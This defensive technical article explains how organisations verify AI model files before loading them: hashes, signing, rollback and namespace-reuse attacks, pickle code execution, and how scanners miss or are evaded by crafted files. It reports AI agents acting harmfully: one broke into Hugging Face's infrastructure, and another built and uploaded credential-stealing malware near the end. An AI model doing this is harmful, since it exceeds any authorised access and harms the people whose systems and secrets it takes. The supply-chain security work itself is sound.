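# Verifying AI model weights and training-data provenance before loading, and the limits of pre-load checks

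## What a model release contains and what can be checked before loading it

An AI model reaches the organisation that will run it as a set of files. The largest files hold the weights, which are numbers the model learned in training. Together with the model's architecture, they determine what it computes. A server loads the files into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and then uses them to answer requests. Many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most downloads go through hubs, websites that store and distribute models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Before loading a model from such a source, an organisation can check whether the files are intact, who published them, how the publisher made them and what data the model was trained on. These checks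 rely on different kinds of evidence, and a model that passes one may fail another.

A fraud on Hugging Face in the spring of 2026 shows what happens when users skip all of these checks. In April OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds names, account numbers and other personal data in text so that software can mask them. Its model card, the document that describes a model and its intended uses, is dated 22 April (OpenAI, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter among the hub's top trending entries. The genuine repository is openai/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostor had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the real PDF. The one difference was that the copy told readers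 to download the repository and run a script, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux or macOS.

The loader script began with decoy code, a dummy model that printed fake training output. It then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity` that, despite its name, verified nothing. The function turned off the security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command shell. More downloads followed, ending with a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the PowerShell call failed without any message.

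The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". It found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Download counts are also easy to inflate. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every web request for certain files, even a request for only a file's header. Hugging Face does not deduplicate the figures by user, so one person with a short script can produce thousands of "downloads". HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the malware, and the number cannot be inferred from the download count.

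Neither the familiar name nor the popularity was evidence of origin. The name in a repository's address identifies an account on the hub, and anyone can open an account and call a repository "privacy-filter". HiddenLayer found a nearly identical loader in six more repositories under another account, several with names borrowed from well-known model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

### The parts of a release

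A model release is everything that ships together to run a model. OpenAI's genuine repository is 17.4 GB. It has a 2.8 GB weights file, a configuration file, a tokenizer, a 372-byte calibration file, a folder of versions in the ONNX format, a model card and a signature file. It has no script at the top level, because users load the model through a general-purpose library they have already installed. Other releases contain more. The table lists the usual parts and shows whether each can carry instructions as well as data.

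| Part | What it holds | Data or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Data only in formats such as safetensors; some older formats can run code when a program opens the file |
| Configuration | Number and size of layers, names of output labels | Mostly data, though some loaders let it point to a code file |
| Tokenizer | Rules for splitting text into the units a model processes | Data, but an edit changes what the model receives |
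| Chat template | The markers and standing text around each user message | Instructions: a small program that can add text to every prompt |
| Code | Custom architecture or loading scripts | Instructions, which run with the user's own rights on the machine |
| Adapter | A small set of additional weights that changes a base model | As for weights |
| Model card | Description and directions for use | Instructions to people |

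The bottom row is easy to overlook. In the Privacy Filter fraud, a person ran the malicious code by following the directions in a copied model card, which didn't require any library to load the model.

A file that contains only data can still be harmful. Google, announcing a tool for signing models, describes a model as an uninspectable collection of weights. A reader who opens the file sees billions of numbers and cannot tell from them what the model will do. Changing the small files around the weights can matter just as much. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and metadata, and finds that publishers who sign their releases often sign only the weights or the packaged program. Others then edit the templates freely, as if they were part of the interface. The paper proposes signing the whole bundle and verifying it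 at the time of use, which blocks the attack by construction. NVIDIA says that it does the signing part for the models in its own catalogue, with one signature over weights, configuration and tokenizer.

### Four questions about the files

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A manifest lists the files in a release with the hash of each. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for a particular file or manifest. Provenance is the record of an artifact's source data, its code, the steps that built it and the parties who handled it. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or a machine, such as which process produced a file. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated environment on a computer that can sign a statement of what software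 it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check that software.

With these tools an organisation can try to settle four questions about a release:

- Are these the intended bytes?
- Who vouched for them?
- How did their maker produce them, and from what data?
- How will the model behave?

The genuine Privacy Filter shows how far apart the answers can lie, even for a careful publisher.

A user who knows which hash to expect can check whether a file's bytes are the right ones. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from openai/privacy-filter*, the record of a copy of the repository, lists a hash for each large file. Two of those files are named model.safetensors, one at the top level and one in a folder called "original". They differ by 5,410 bytes out of 2.8 billion and have entirely different hashes. They may well hold the same numbers under different labels, but comparing hashes cannot confirm this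 because it shows only whether the files are identical. The expected hash must also come from somewhere other than the suspect download, since every file in the fake repository would have matched a hash list made by its uploader.

The repository includes a signature whose certificate names an e-mail address at openai.com. The signed manifest, once decoded, lists four files, all from the "original" folder. The signature does not cover the ONNX versions or the top-level weights, which OpenAI's own usage instructions load. For the unsigned files, the evidence of origin is that they are in OpenAI's account on the hub. That is far better evidence than the impostor could offer, but it depends on the security of the account and the hub.

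OpenAI's announcement is the only source on how the model was made and what data it was trained on. The developers turned a pretrained language model into a classifier and trained it further on "a mixture of publicly available and synthetic data". The announcement names no training dataset, so nobody outside the company can use it to find out whether a given document was in the training set, and a valid signature on the weights would not help.

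Evidence about a model's behaviour comes from running it. OpenAI reports that its model for detecting personal data had a recall of 98.04% on a standard benchmark, so it missed about 2% of the personal data there, and warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers. Such figures cover only the inputs tested, so they cannot rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger.

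An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. A file can match its expected hash and still be malicious, if it was malicious when someone computed the hash. The fake loader fetched its command from an outside site, so the attacker could change what it did at any time without changing its hash. A valid signature ties a file to a publisher, but an intruder may have compromised the publisher. Google says that signing lets users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Even a complete and accurate record of the training data does not show what the model learned from it. Excellent test results are of little use if the server loads a different file from the one the testers used.

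All four questions concern integrity in a broad sense. Hashes address integrity in the strict sense, which means that nobody has altered the weights. Confidentiality, which means that nobody has stolen them, is a separate matter. Copying a file leaves its hash unchanged, so a thief can take the weights of a private model and every integrity check will still pass. According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of industry practitioners, participants listed as separate open problems whether a downloaded model really comes from its claimed authors without tampering and how to prevent unauthorised access to models. Confidentiality is moot for the published weights of an open-weight model, but it still matters for an adapter that a company has trained on its own records.

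### From the dataset to GPU memory

*Sentry* (2025), which presents a system for authenticating machine-learning files, defines the machine learning supply chain as the operations from data collection through training and evaluation to deployment. Different teams, and often different companies, handle these stages. In Google's account, one group trains a large model, another adapts it to a task and a third builds it into an application, and each group passes its files to the next through a hub. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, a set of slides by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues for a 2025 conference paper, adapts a standard diagram of attacks on open-source software by replacing "build" with "train". The resulting diagram shows eight points where an attacker can interfere. It ends when the consumer receives the model, but someone who wants to know what a server is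 running has to follow the model through several more steps.

An attacker who can place chosen examples in the training data may change how the trained model behaves, a technique called data poisoning. An attacker can also alter the training code or break into the repository that holds it. During training, an attacker can target the machines or the software they depend on. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists framework libraries and hardware drivers among these dependencies. Changes made at this stage are especially hard for later checks to catch, because the publisher will unknowingly hash and sign the altered model.

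After training, someone converts the weights to another file format or to lower precision, which produces a new file with a new hash. The conversion is legitimate, but a dishonest or careless converter can make other changes at the same time, and the original publisher's signature does not cover the new file. The converter then uploads the file to a hub, where an attacker may post a modified version, imitate a publisher or break into the hub itself. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Organisations that had recorded the hashes of their models before July could check this for their own files, while others had to rely on the hub's investigation.

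The files usually go from the hub to the organisation's internal registry, where it stores models for use, and the registry copies them to each server's disk. Employees, automated build systems and any intruder who has gained the rights of either can alter the files in the registry or on the disk. The serving process then reads the files into GPU memory, where an administrator or a compromised program can still change them. A check on the disk copy will not detect that change.

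Verifying a signature made at the end of training can expose later changes to the model, up to its first conversion. It cannot reveal poisoned training data or changes made after the last verification. Google therefore recommends verifying the signature whenever someone uploads a model to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it as the starting point for further training.

### An invented company

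Organisations tend to concentrate their checks at a deployment gate, where they decide once, before deployment, whether a model may enter production. A load event occurs whenever a serving process reads weights, an adapter or configuration into memory. This happens when the process starts or restarts, when a server is added to handle more traffic, or when files are swapped in a running system. Thousands of load events may follow one approval, and the approval covers each load event only if the process reads the files that the reviewers approved.

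Suppose an insurance company wants to summarise customer letters on its own servers. It chooses an open-weight model with 30 billion weights. The developer stores each weight in 16 bits, so the model takes up 60 GB, too much for the company's 48 GB GPUs. Quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision, reduces this to about 15 GB at 4 bits per weight, plus a little overhead. The company could do the conversion itself, but a volunteer has already put a 4-bit version on the hub. The company's engineers have trained an adapter on several years of claims correspondence, and the server will apply it to the 4-bit model.

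The developer signed the original 60 GB release, but the company will instead load a volunteer's conversion of those weights, an adapter that exists only within the company, and a configuration, tokenizer and chat template that may come from either the developer or the volunteer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that modern deployments may combine models, adapters and prompt templates in this way at run time, so the system that answers customers exists only once the server assembles it. The developer never tested that combination, and its signature does not cover it. Before the gate, the company's reviewers need a hash for each file, a reason to trust the volunteer's conversion or a plan to replace it, some record of what went into the adapter, and tests of the assembled model.

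## How hashes and signatures tie files to a publisher

If the insurance company decides not to trust the volunteer's 4-bit file and converts the developer's original 60 GB release itself, it needs to know that it has the developer's real files. A list of hashes from the hub cannot prove this, because an attacker who replaces the files can also replace the list. A signature makes the list much harder to forge. The publisher signs the list with a secret that the hub does not hold, and the user checks the signature against an identity learned from a source other than the hub.

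NVIDIA and IBM both sign models using OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a standard for models of any size and file format.

### Signing a release

A signing program first reads every file in the release and computes a hash of each, usually with SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long whatever the file's size. This is the slow part for a large model. If a disk delivers 2 GB per second, reading 60 GB takes 30 seconds, and everyone who verifies the release has to repeat it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains that hashing each file separately lets a computer work on several at once. A signer can split extremely large files into portions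 for the same reason.

The program then writes each file's path and hash into the manifest in a standard form, so the same files always produce the same manifest. It can also compute a root hash, a single digest that covers the whole release.

Three wrappers go around the manifest. The innermost is an in-toto statement, an open format for claims about software. It lists what the claims are about, here the files and their hashes, and has room for further claims, such as the contents of a model card. The second wrapper, a Dead Simple Signing Envelope, holds the statement and its signature. The outermost is a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the result as a detached signature, a separate file (model.sig by default) stored beside the model that leaves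 the other files unchanged.

Red Hat compares putting one signature over a manifest with two older practices. Some software publishers sign a whole package as one block, so a user who needs a single file must download and check everything. Others sign each file separately, so a user can combine signed weights from one version with a signed configuration from another without failing any check. A single signature over a manifest avoids both problems.

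OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign. With a bare key pair, the publisher signs with a private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. A certificate adds a name to the public key, and either a certificate authority or the publisher itself vouches for that name. In both cases, the publisher usually has to keep the private key secret for years.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers "keyless" signing, which uses a new key each time. A developer or an automated training job logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a token identifying it. The signing program creates a temporary key pair and sends the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate tying the temporary public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to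 sign one model. The program signs the statement and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a transparency log, which is a public append-only record of signing events.

Rekor returns a proof that it has recorded the entry. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single top hash remains. The proof contains the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the top hash from the entry, which is about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. The entry also includes a timestamp showing that the signing took place before the certificate expired, so users can still verify the model long afterwards.

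Because the log is public, anyone can see which identity signed something and when. If the insurance company doesn't want to publish that information about its in-house adapter, it can sign the adapter with its own certificates or run a private copy of Sigstore, since OMS supports both.

### Checking a signature

A verifier removes the wrappers from the outside in. For a keyless signature, it takes these steps:

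1. It checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid.
2. It compares the identity in the certificate, and the provider that vouched for that identity, with the ones the user expects.
3. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the manifest.
4. It computes the hash of each file on the disk again.
5. It compares the files and hashes with the manifest and accepts the release only if everything matches.

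The second step matters most because an impostor can pass the other four. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter, for example, could have done so by signing the release with a throwaway e-mail account. CoSAI therefore advises users to check the signer's identity against their organisation's policy before they check the files.

The user must also learn the signer's expected identity from somewhere other than the download. A model card in the same repository is not a reliable source, because an impostor can copy the card and change the address. IBM's verification instructions for its Granite models specify a particular ibm.com address and IBM's own login service as the provider. The provider matters because an e-mail address is only as reliable as the login service that confirmed it.

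Suppose the developer's release has three files, with these invented hashes in its signed manifest:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest |
|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 9f2c… |
| config.json | 41be… |
| tokenizer.json | c07a… |

Suppose an attacker changes one byte of config.json, so that its hash becomes e85d…. The signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but the file's new hash doesn't match the one listed there, so a correct verifier rejects the whole release. If the attacker also writes e85d… into the manifest, the hashes match but the signature is no longer valid. In a similar demonstration by Red Hat, the tool reported a signature mismatch after someone deleted config.json from a signed copy of an IBM Granite model.

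Next, the attacker leaves the three files alone and adds a fourth, a chat template. A verifier that checks only the files listed in the manifest will accept the release, because all three hashes match. A loader that looks for a template by file name will then use the attacker's. A correct verifier also lists the folder's contents and rejects any file that is not in the manifest. IBM tells users to make sure, before verifying, that nobody has added, removed or modified files. Its command ignores two items used by the version-control system Git. Such exceptions need care, because the verifier will not detect an unsigned file in an ignored location.

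CoSAI points out that users can verify just the files they need, which helps when a repository offers the same model in several formats. This is safe only if the loader reads no other files.

In the last case, the attacker alters the weights and deletes model.sig. Without that file, the verifier cannot distinguish the altered release from one that the developer never signed. If the company's policy requires this developer's signature, a correct verifier stops the model from loading. A tool that only prints a warning loads the altered weights anyway. The signature requirement has to be part of the company's own policy, where someone who controls the download cannot remove it.

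### Pinning one file or trusting a signer

Instead of checking signatures, a company can also use digest pinning, which means loading only the artifact that matches a specified hash. If the company pins the root hash of the developer's release, any change to the covered files will cause a mismatch, no matter who made it. But a pin doesn't show where a file came from, so a company that pins a malicious file will keep loading it. Every legitimate update also requires a new pin, so someone must decide each time whether to trust the new hash.

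A signature policy accepts anything the named identity has ever signed, so new releases pass without extra work, but old ones pass too. Suppose the developer signs version 1.0 in February and a corrected version 1.1 in May. In a rollback attack, someone who controls a download mirror can offer the February files, with their genuine signature, labelled as 1.1. The identity is right, the signature is valid and every hash matches. The attacker could also substitute a different model from the same developer, such as an experimental one not meant for customers. The signed manifest prevents the attacker from mixing files from two releases, but not from replacing one complete release with another.

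The publisher can narrow the gap by putting the model's name and version inside the signed statement. The verifier then compares them with the name and version the company asked for, and the February files fail because their signed version is 1.0. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced OMS in June 2025, they listed custom annotations as a future feature and the model version among the details still to be added. A company should therefore check whether the signed statement includes the name and version before relying on this protection.

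If the company relies on the mirror to identify the latest version, the mirror can list 1.0 as the latest even when version numbers are signed. To guard against this, the company must record the highest version it has accepted and refuse anything lower. With keyless signatures, it could also refuse anything the log recorded before a chosen date.

| What arrives | Pinned hash | Trusted identity only | Identity, name and required version |
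|---|---|---|---|
| The expected release with one file altered | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| An older release by the same signer | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Another model by the same signer | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A genuine new version | Reject until someone updates the pin | Accept | Accept once the policy allows it |
| A harmful release that the publisher signed | Accept if someone pinned it | Accept | Accept |

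The insurance company can combine the two methods by checking the developer's signature when the release first arrives, then pinning the release's root hash for later use. The signature gives the company a reason to accept that hash, and the pin prevents a later substitution, but only if the serving system enforces the pin each time it loads the model.

### Files outside the signature

A user who correctly verifies the partial signature on OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter can still run weights that the signature does not cover.

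*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested attacks that use unsigned templates and metadata to manipulate what users see without changing the weights. The test changes were harmless, such as adding a banner to the model's answer. On five recent models, the attacks succeeded 91 to 100% of the time without any defence, and still succeeded 75 to 82% of the time when signatures covered the weights but not the templates and metadata.

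The researchers attribute success rates below 100% to the way programs format, parse and filter the output. The altered files lay outside the signature, so checking it could not have exposed them, and the drop doesn't show that partial signing gives partial protection.

### Stolen keys and insiders

Someone who steals a publisher's private key can sign any file, and verifiers will accept it. The publisher has to revoke the key and warn everyone who trusts it. Its genuine older releases also become suspect unless independent records show that the publisher signed them before the theft. CoSAI cites the risk of leaked keys as a reason to prefer short-lived certificates.

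Keyless signing removes the long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over the developer's login or the training job's identity can obtain a new certificate and sign with it. An employee with permission to sign does not need to break in. Rekor will record this insider's signature like any other, and a verifier that looks for a log entry will find one. Sigstore argues that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them because the log records each signing event, but this claim is too strong. The log makes the signature visible, but someone at the publisher must compare the log with the list of intended releases, notice the extra entry and warn users, some of whom may already have loaded the model.

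CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends adding a second signed statement at publication, so that users can check both stages. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in its catalogue. That signature can reveal changes made on the model's way to users, but not changes made earlier inside NVIDIA.

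### When a stranger takes over a name

Many users check neither a hash nor a signature. Their code requests a model from the hub by its author and name, then downloads whatever is there. In the Privacy Filter fraud, the attacker's account name differed from OpenAI's, which a careful user could have noticed. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a method that gives the attacker exactly the right name.

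Researchers found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old account name. A stranger can then recreate a deleted model at its old address, and code that still uses that address will download the stranger's version.

The attack is harder to notice after a company has moved its models to a new account, for instance after an acquisition. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and their owners have no reason to change the code. If the company then deletes its old account, a stranger can register the name and upload a model at the old address, and that model takes priority over the redirect. Users may see no interruption, whereas deletion without a transfer causes errors for as long as the address is empty.

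Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They found that both offered models from Hugging Face whose original authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model with code that opened a connection back to their own servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that hosted them. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited reach, while on Azure they obtained the permissions of the serving endpoint. They removed the code afterwards.

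They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. Some references were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a company might not think to look. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. In September 2025 they wrote that the underlying risk remained.

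The first recommendation is to request a specific commit, the identifier of one recorded state of a repository. If someone else recreates the repository with different files, it will not contain that commit, so the request will fail. Another suggestion is for the organisation to keep a checked copy in its own storage, so that it no longer depends on the hub's names.

A signature protects against a reused account name only if the verifier requires the original publisher's identity. Otherwise, the name's new owner can sign a malicious model under a different identity, and the verifier will load it because the signature is valid. But if a hub issued signing identities based on account names and let strangers reuse those names, a stranger would inherit the old publisher's identity. Designers of signing systems can avoid this by basing the identity on an account number that the hub never reuses.

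### Who signs models

Google's security team (2023) planned for machine-learning software to sign models when saving them and verify them when loading them, and for model hubs to mark signed models with a badge. Progress since then has been uneven.

NVIDIA has gone furthest, signing all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed models have a "Signed" badge, and users can verify them with open-source tools and NVIDIA's public certificate. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download that certificate from the same catalogue service, so an intruder who controlled the service could replace both the model and the certificate. A cautious user should therefore keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier date or confirm it through another channel.

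IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing uses. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors uploaded models as usual and Google's hub Kaggle automatically signed for them, using the uploader's identity on the hub. It also describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle, but the work it reports is an experiment, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle now signs models routinely.

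On Hugging Face, signing appears to be left to individual publishers. In April 2025, Red Hat still listed integration with the hub as future work, but a publisher can add a signature file to its own repository, as OpenAI did with Privacy Filter. One partly signed OpenAI release and IBM's experimental signatures are not enough to show that the large open-weight developers usually sign their releases. The insurance company has to check the specific release it wants for a signature and find out from the developer which identity to expect.

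Signing also has little effect unless users check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers are adopting OMS but that enforcement in serving systems is still manual.

### What a signature is worth

In CoSAI's account, a publisher makes a signed claim about a model, and the user decides whether to believe that publisher. If the claim turns out to be false, the signature ties it to whoever made it, and users can stop trusting that identity. Users also no longer need to trust every hub and mirror that distributes the model. CoSAI writes that the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated".

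Signing prevents undetected changes to signed files, as long as users verify the signature and know which signer to expect. It does not prevent rollback, because a distributor can still serve an older signed release. CoSAI claims that signing makes publishers immune to accusations of negligence when something fails, but offers no legal argument. A valid signature could equally help show that a faulty model came from the publisher.

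*Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues for signing models because attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in the supply chain for open models. It proposes that publishers sign their models with Sigstore and use cryptography to prove properties of their training datasets. In their slides, Meiklejohn and colleagues call signing a "first step" that provides "a basic notion of integrity". *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposes including datasets and related files in the signed manifest, so that an organisation could identify every model trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

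The main objection is that a signature only identifies the signer. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest publisher of a converted model can validly sign a file that contains a backdoor. The signature does not prove that the file is a faithful conversion of the developer's weights.

Signing also doesn't always make an attacker accountable. Google argued in a 2023 post that a tampered model will either fail verification or lead back to the attacker, but a keyless signature may lead only to an e-mail account that the attacker has just opened. The threat of losing trust deters companies with reputations to protect, such as NVIDIA or IBM, but hardly deters a stranger who can open another account.

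The objection is sound, but it mostly applies to expecting too much of signatures. For the insurance company, a valid signature from the expected developer rules out tampering by the hub, a mirror or anyone who has taken over the developer's old account name, if the signature covers every file the server will load. The company still depends on the developer's honesty and security. CoSAI therefore allows for policies that reject certain files regardless of who signed them. Its example is a ban on models in pickle, one of the older formats that can run code.

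## Checks for hidden code in model files

CoSAI's example of a ban on pickle files makes sense because loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects, and a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding one. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out those instructions in order. Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025) that some instructions create simple values, while others import a Python function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. A legitimate model file uses this to call a function that turns stored numbers back into layers, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has sent the model a prompt, and with the same rights as the program that loaded the file.

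Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) with its shape and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only as pickle. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository, so a company that wants the safer version should delete the pickle file before loading anything.

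### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`, which has been on by default since version 2.6. This mode still follows the instructions in a pickle file, but lets them call only a short list of functions, mostly PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding tensors. If the file names any other function, loading stops with an error. This blocks the usual attack, because the functions that run system commands are not on the list.

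The mode also refuses some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them, or 15%, contained a model the mode would not load. Some libraries avoid the problem by switching the mode off in their own code. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this, so a user who loads a model through it loses the protection without choosing to.

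PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions a genuine model of that type could need, and blocks the rest. In a test on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, PickleBall and `weights_only` both blocked every malicious model, but PickleBall loaded 80% of the harmless ones and `weights_only` loaded 62%. All 95 harmless models that `weights_only` blocked came from four libraries for text analysis, speech and image recognition, so a company that serves an ordinary language model is less likely to have harmless models blocked.

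A list of permitted names is reliable only if the names still refer to the original functions. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) replaced a standard Python component on PyTorch's list with an altered copy. Model files that used the permitted name then ran the researchers' code, and `weights_only` stopped only 39 of 1,000 such files. The victim must first install the attacker's package, but model cards routinely tell users to install packages. A reviewer should therefore check every package a repository requires, as well as the model file.

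### Code shipped with the weights

Some models use a new kind of layer that the user's existing software does not support, so their developers have to publish the Python code that applies the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs this code if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs.

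When the setting is off, the library does not run the repository's Python files, so a model that depends on them fails to load. A company needs both this protection and `weights_only`, because the setting does not make pickle files safe and `weights_only` does not restrict the Python files.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. The researchers also read more than 600 developer discussions about the setting that allows such code to run. Many developers believed the setting only let the library read metadata, and some confused it with choosing a particular version of the repository. None of the five hosting platforms in the study fully isolated custom code while a model loaded. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a similar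 weakness. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the intruder used a dataset's loading code and a template in its configuration to run commands on one of the company's machines.

If a company can't avoid custom code, someone should read it and pin the commit they read. Otherwise the repository's owner, or anyone who steals the owner's password, can replace the code after the review.

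### How scanners work

Scanners look for malicious files before anyone loads them. Siddiq and colleagues report that Hugging Face runs several on every upload, including the antivirus program ClamAV, a pickle scanner called PickleScan and products from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

Most pickle scanners are static, meaning they read the file's instructions without running them. They list the functions that the file would import and compare them with a denylist of forbidden functions or an allowlist of permitted ones. A denylist misses any dangerous function that nobody thought to include. An allowlist flags every function that isn't on it, including many harmless ones.

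Other scanners load the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and record the operating system calls made during loading. Starting another program or opening a network connection would be suspicious. This takes more computing time, and malicious code may detect the sandbox and stay inactive until it runs on a real machine.

A format check compares a file's structure with the rules of its format. It can find data in places where a legitimate file has none, even if the scanner doesn't recognise the data.

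### Misses and false alarms

The table combines the 2025 test by Kellas and colleagues with a 2026 test by Pradhan and colleagues, who used 3,000 malicious files and 3,000 popular text-generation models that they presumed harmless. For the two restricted loaders, a false alarm means the loader refused a harmless model.

| Tool | Method | Missed in 2025 (of 84) | False alarms in 2025 (of 252) | Missed in 2026 (of 3,000) | False alarms in 2026 (of 3,000) |
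|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| PickleScan | Denylist | Not tested | Not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
| Fickling | Static analysis with an allowlist | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | Trial loading | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| `weights_only` | Restricted loading | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loading | 0 | 51 | Not tested | Not tested |

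ModelScan's results differ so much because the two tests used different kinds of attack. Nearly all the malicious files in the 2025 test came from Hugging Face, where earlier researchers had found them. For the 2026 test, Pradhan and colleagues designed files to avoid the scanners' lists. They made the 3,000 files by putting a small set of harmful commands into 1,000 ordinary models in three different ways, so a scanner that lacked one entry could miss a thousand files. The 2026 figures therefore measure how a scanner performs against someone who has studied it, not what share of everyday malware it misses.

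Scanner developers can add each newly published trick to their denylists, but attackers have many alternatives. Pradhan and colleagues also ran the tools on 57 files from PickleCloak, an earlier project that searched common machine-learning libraries for functions an attacker could misuse. PickleScan flagged seven, ModelScan flagged none, and `weights_only` stopped all 57.

ModelTracer's 40 misses in 2025 had a different cause. It raised an alarm when a model started a program, opened a connection or changed file permissions, but not when the model read or wrote files, so a model that copied a password file could pass.

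Fickling caught every malicious file in the 2026 test, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. Reviewers have little reason to take warnings seriously when almost every model triggers one. Even one false alarm can take hours to resolve. When Hugging Face's scanner marked a popular flair model as suspicious, Kellas and colleagues had to check the model's operations and then flair's source code before concluding that the model was harmless.

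Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples of their three attacks to Hugging Face. The hub's version of PickleScan, which uses an allowlist as well as a denylist, marked two as suspicious but missed the one that relied on an altered Python component. The other four scanners marked none of the three.

These scanners mainly examine saved model files, so they provide little information about the Python code beside them. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on repositories with custom code, and none flagged any code that runs during loading. A tool that searches for known malware patterns matched something in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a harmless 3D graphics format.

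### A malicious repository with no weights

On 24 November 2026 an attacker exploited this gap by publishing a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned from a new account. The security company JFrog reported the case, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes it in detail. The model's configuration file directed the transformers library to malicious Python files, which would run for anyone who had turned on `trust_remote_code`. The same code was in two pickle files, which `weights_only` would have blocked.

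The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after publication, the code ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's secrets. JFrog concluded with high confidence from the leaked data that an AI agent called ARTEX had used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to build, upload and test the model. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

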